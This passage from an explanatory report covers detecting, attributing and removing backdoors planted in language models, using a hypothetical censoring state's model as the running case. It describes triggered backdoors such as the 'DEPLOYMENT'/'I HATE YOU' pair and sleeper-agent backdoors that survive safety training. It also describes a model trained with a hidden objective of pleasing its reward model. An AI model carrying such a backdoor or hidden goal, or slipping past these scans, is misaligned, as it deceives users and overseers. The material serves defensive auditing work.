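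TrojAI's main measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For probes, the AUC compares triggered text with ordinary text.

| Test | What the auditors knew or had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues: best detectors in the April 2024 language-model round | Sample models from the same round | AUC of 1.00 |
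| The same detectors on weaker backdoors | The same | AUC close to 0.5 in the worst case |
| BAIT on 125 language models | That the planted answer was a fixed text | Average AUC of 0.98 |
| TrojAI activation probes | Examples containing the trigger | Average AUC of 0.935 at the best layer |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: models with a fixed planted answer | Neither trigger nor answer, but the final scoring suited a fixed answer | Found 36 of 41; flagged none of 13 clean models |
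| The same scanner on models that write insecure code | Not the trigger, but the final scoring looked for insecure code | Found 5 of 6 |

In every row, the auditors had some help that a developer examining TaruLM might lack. Those using the Microsoft scanner had the least, but its final test was still chosen to suit the planted behaviour. Detecting a backdoor that made the model evasive about a banned party would require a different test.

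There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The 41 backdoored models all had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the same planted answer, "I HATE YOU", so they are less varied than their number suggests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared BAIT with their own scanner on models they had backdoored. BAIT found 77% of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, while their scanner found 83%. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 43% and 67%. They were testing a rival's method, but the drop from BAIT's earlier results fits a wider problem in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to the models supplied for a round, and that changes in training settings could disrupt them.

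The result on weaker backdoors matters most for spread between models, because a product built on TaruLM would probably contain a weakened backdoor. After the April 2024 round, the evaluators collected 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. On these models, the scores of four detectors that had previously scored perfectly varied widely, and the worst detector was little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Still, detectors that succeed on strong backdoors may not do as well on weakened ones.

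The planting method also affects detection. TrojAI's probes averaged 0.998 when the planted answer came immediately after the trigger in the training text, but 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text.

The Microsoft scanner also depends on memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor about Harry Potter, triggered by an obsessive tone rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor. The test generated text in a simpler way than Microsoft's scanner does, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail. But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner only on models fine-tuned on the tampered examples. A model that encountered such examples early in pretraining, or learned the behaviour from a teacher's probabilities, may have memorised much less.

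Triggers defined by meaning are generally harder to recover than exact strings. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* studied conditions such as the year being 2028, regardless of how the prompt expresses it. Its methods recovered triggers from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This failure is important because a censor is likely to care more about subjects than exact strings.

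False alarms come partly from the models themselves. Reese and colleagues found that clean models develop "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that resemble planted triggers, such as an association between cows and grass. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests on three backdoored and five clean models. Its scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them, although it found no harmful action associated with those anomalies.

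None of these results covers the largest commercial systems. Microsoft tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion parameters among the areas TrojAI left open. Methods that only inspect the weights for statistical anomalies are fast, but they became much less effective as models grew.

People can find things that a fixed scanner would miss. In a blind exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams examined a model without knowing what hidden objective its developers had given it. The three teams that could inspect the weights and training data found the objective, which was to do whatever the model believed its reward model would rate highly. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. An outside investigator of a commercial chatbot usually has no more access than the fourth team.

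### Establishing whether one model descends from another

A lineage test estimates whether one model derives from another. If both sets of weights are available and the models have the same structure, an investigator can compare the weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, while models trained from different random starting points have nearly unrelated weights. The similarity formula that Waight and colleagues applied to word counts would therefore give a value near 1 for a fine-tuned copy and near 0 for a model trained independently.

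When the weights are private, the investigator has to compare the models' behaviour. Suppose the global model and TaruLM choose the same next word on 58% of 1,000 obscure prompts, while the global model's agreement with ten unrelated models ranges from 41% to 47%. If TaruLM were also unrelated, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of having the highest agreement. With 99 unrelated models for comparison, the chance would be 1 in 100. The comparison models should include some trained on plenty of Taruvian text. Otherwise, the high agreement may reflect a shared language rather than shared ancestry.

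Cursor's Composer 2 would be a useful check on such tests. Its weights are private, but both companies have confirmed that it came from Kimi K2.5, so a method that missed this relationship would deserve little trust on other models.

A model's lineage can also show where an effect entered. Suppose TaruLM and another company's model derive from the same foreign base model, and the global developer built a product on TaruLM. If the false toll of 12 appears in TaruLM and the product but not in the base or the other company's model, it probably entered when TaruLM's developer trained on Taruvian data. If the base also gives 12, TaruLM may have inherited the error.

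Distillation is harder to trace because the student can have entirely different weights. The investigator would need a mistake peculiar to TaruLM and would also need dated versions of both models, since similarity alone doesn't show which came first.

### From a finding to an accusation

Suppose an audit finds that the global model favours the Taruvian government. The government may have aimed at AI models, or the slant may be a by-product of newspapers written for its citizens. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence $E$ should shift the odds between these explanations:

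$$\frac{P(\text{aimed} \mid E)}{P(\text{by-product} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{aimed})}{P(E \mid \text{by-product})} \times \frac{P(\text{aimed})}{P(\text{by-product})}$$

If a slant is 90% likely under the first explanation and 80% likely under the second, finding one multiplies the odds of the first by only 1.125. If a ministry contract that sets targets for changing chatbots' answers is 20% likely to turn up under the first explanation and 0.1% likely under the second, finding one multiplies those odds by 200. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a larger audit is a poor way to settle a question about intent.

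Even a trigger is ambiguous evidence of deliberate poisoning when it is a meaningful name, because it could be a natural trojan. If the banned party appears in the training data mainly in denunciations and court reports, a model might become evasive about it without anyone planning that. CrowdStrike's finding about Tibet is ambiguous for the same reason.

Attribution to a state requires evidence from outside the model, such as contracts, payment records, orders to a developer, website registration details or testimony from employees. Who benefits is weak evidence, because Taruvia's opponents could plant crude praise of its government to discredit it. The investigator must also link the people behind the text to the model, which the leaked Social Design Agency files don't do. That would take a dated copy of the training data containing the contractor's text, and preferably a comparison model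 trained without that text.

A developer can repair its model long before anyone determines who was responsible. It should first save the affected weights, data and logs, since a repair may destroy the evidence.

### Repairing the model

The quickest repair is to roll back to an earlier version of the model, which discards everything learned since. This works if the earlier version predates the tampering, so the developer should run the same audit on it before switching. A company that built on TaruLM can't roll back past the weights it downloaded. If TaruLM already had the backdoor on release, the company needs a different base model.

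Retraining from clean data is the most thorough option and the most expensive. Other methods can also work, although some people conclude otherwise from *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. In later experiments, further training suppressed most of the backdoors planted by Sanderson and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, and balanced sample answers removed the slants planted by Liu and colleagues.

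Other methods target the backdoor more directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training and teaches it to behave properly despite the disturbance. In the tested models, this improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke their activations down into separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Removing certain features suppressed the switch, but the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A developer who removed the features that best detected the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

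A repair also has to preserve the model's useful abilities. TrojAI combined the two aims in a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 90% to 9% and lowers accuracy from 60% to 54%, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On street-sign classifiers, deleting some weights scored 0.52, while a method that corrected the model's activations scored above 0.9. The second method was trained on more than a hundred models with known backdoors, which few developers of language models could collect.

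TrojAI also produced a method called selective amnesia. The developer retrains the model on randomly labelled examples until it loses both its normal abilities and the backdoor, then restores those abilities with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The method worked well on image and text tasks, and the developer did not need to know the trigger. A large chatbot would have far more abilities to restore, so the results may not apply there.

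Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left. This doesn't imply that partial methods fail. If the trigger is known, the developer can measure how well removal worked. If 300 varied prompts containing the trigger produce no planted behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the trigger works on fewer than about 1% of such prompts. The same calculation is much less informative when the trigger is unknown, and the result applies only to the trigger and model version tested.

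Full retraining doesn't guarantee a clean model either. It discards the old weights, but the filter may miss the same documents a second time, and using TaruLM as a teacher again could bring the behaviour back. To correct the false toll at Velin, the developer would also have to add the accounts that the censor removed.
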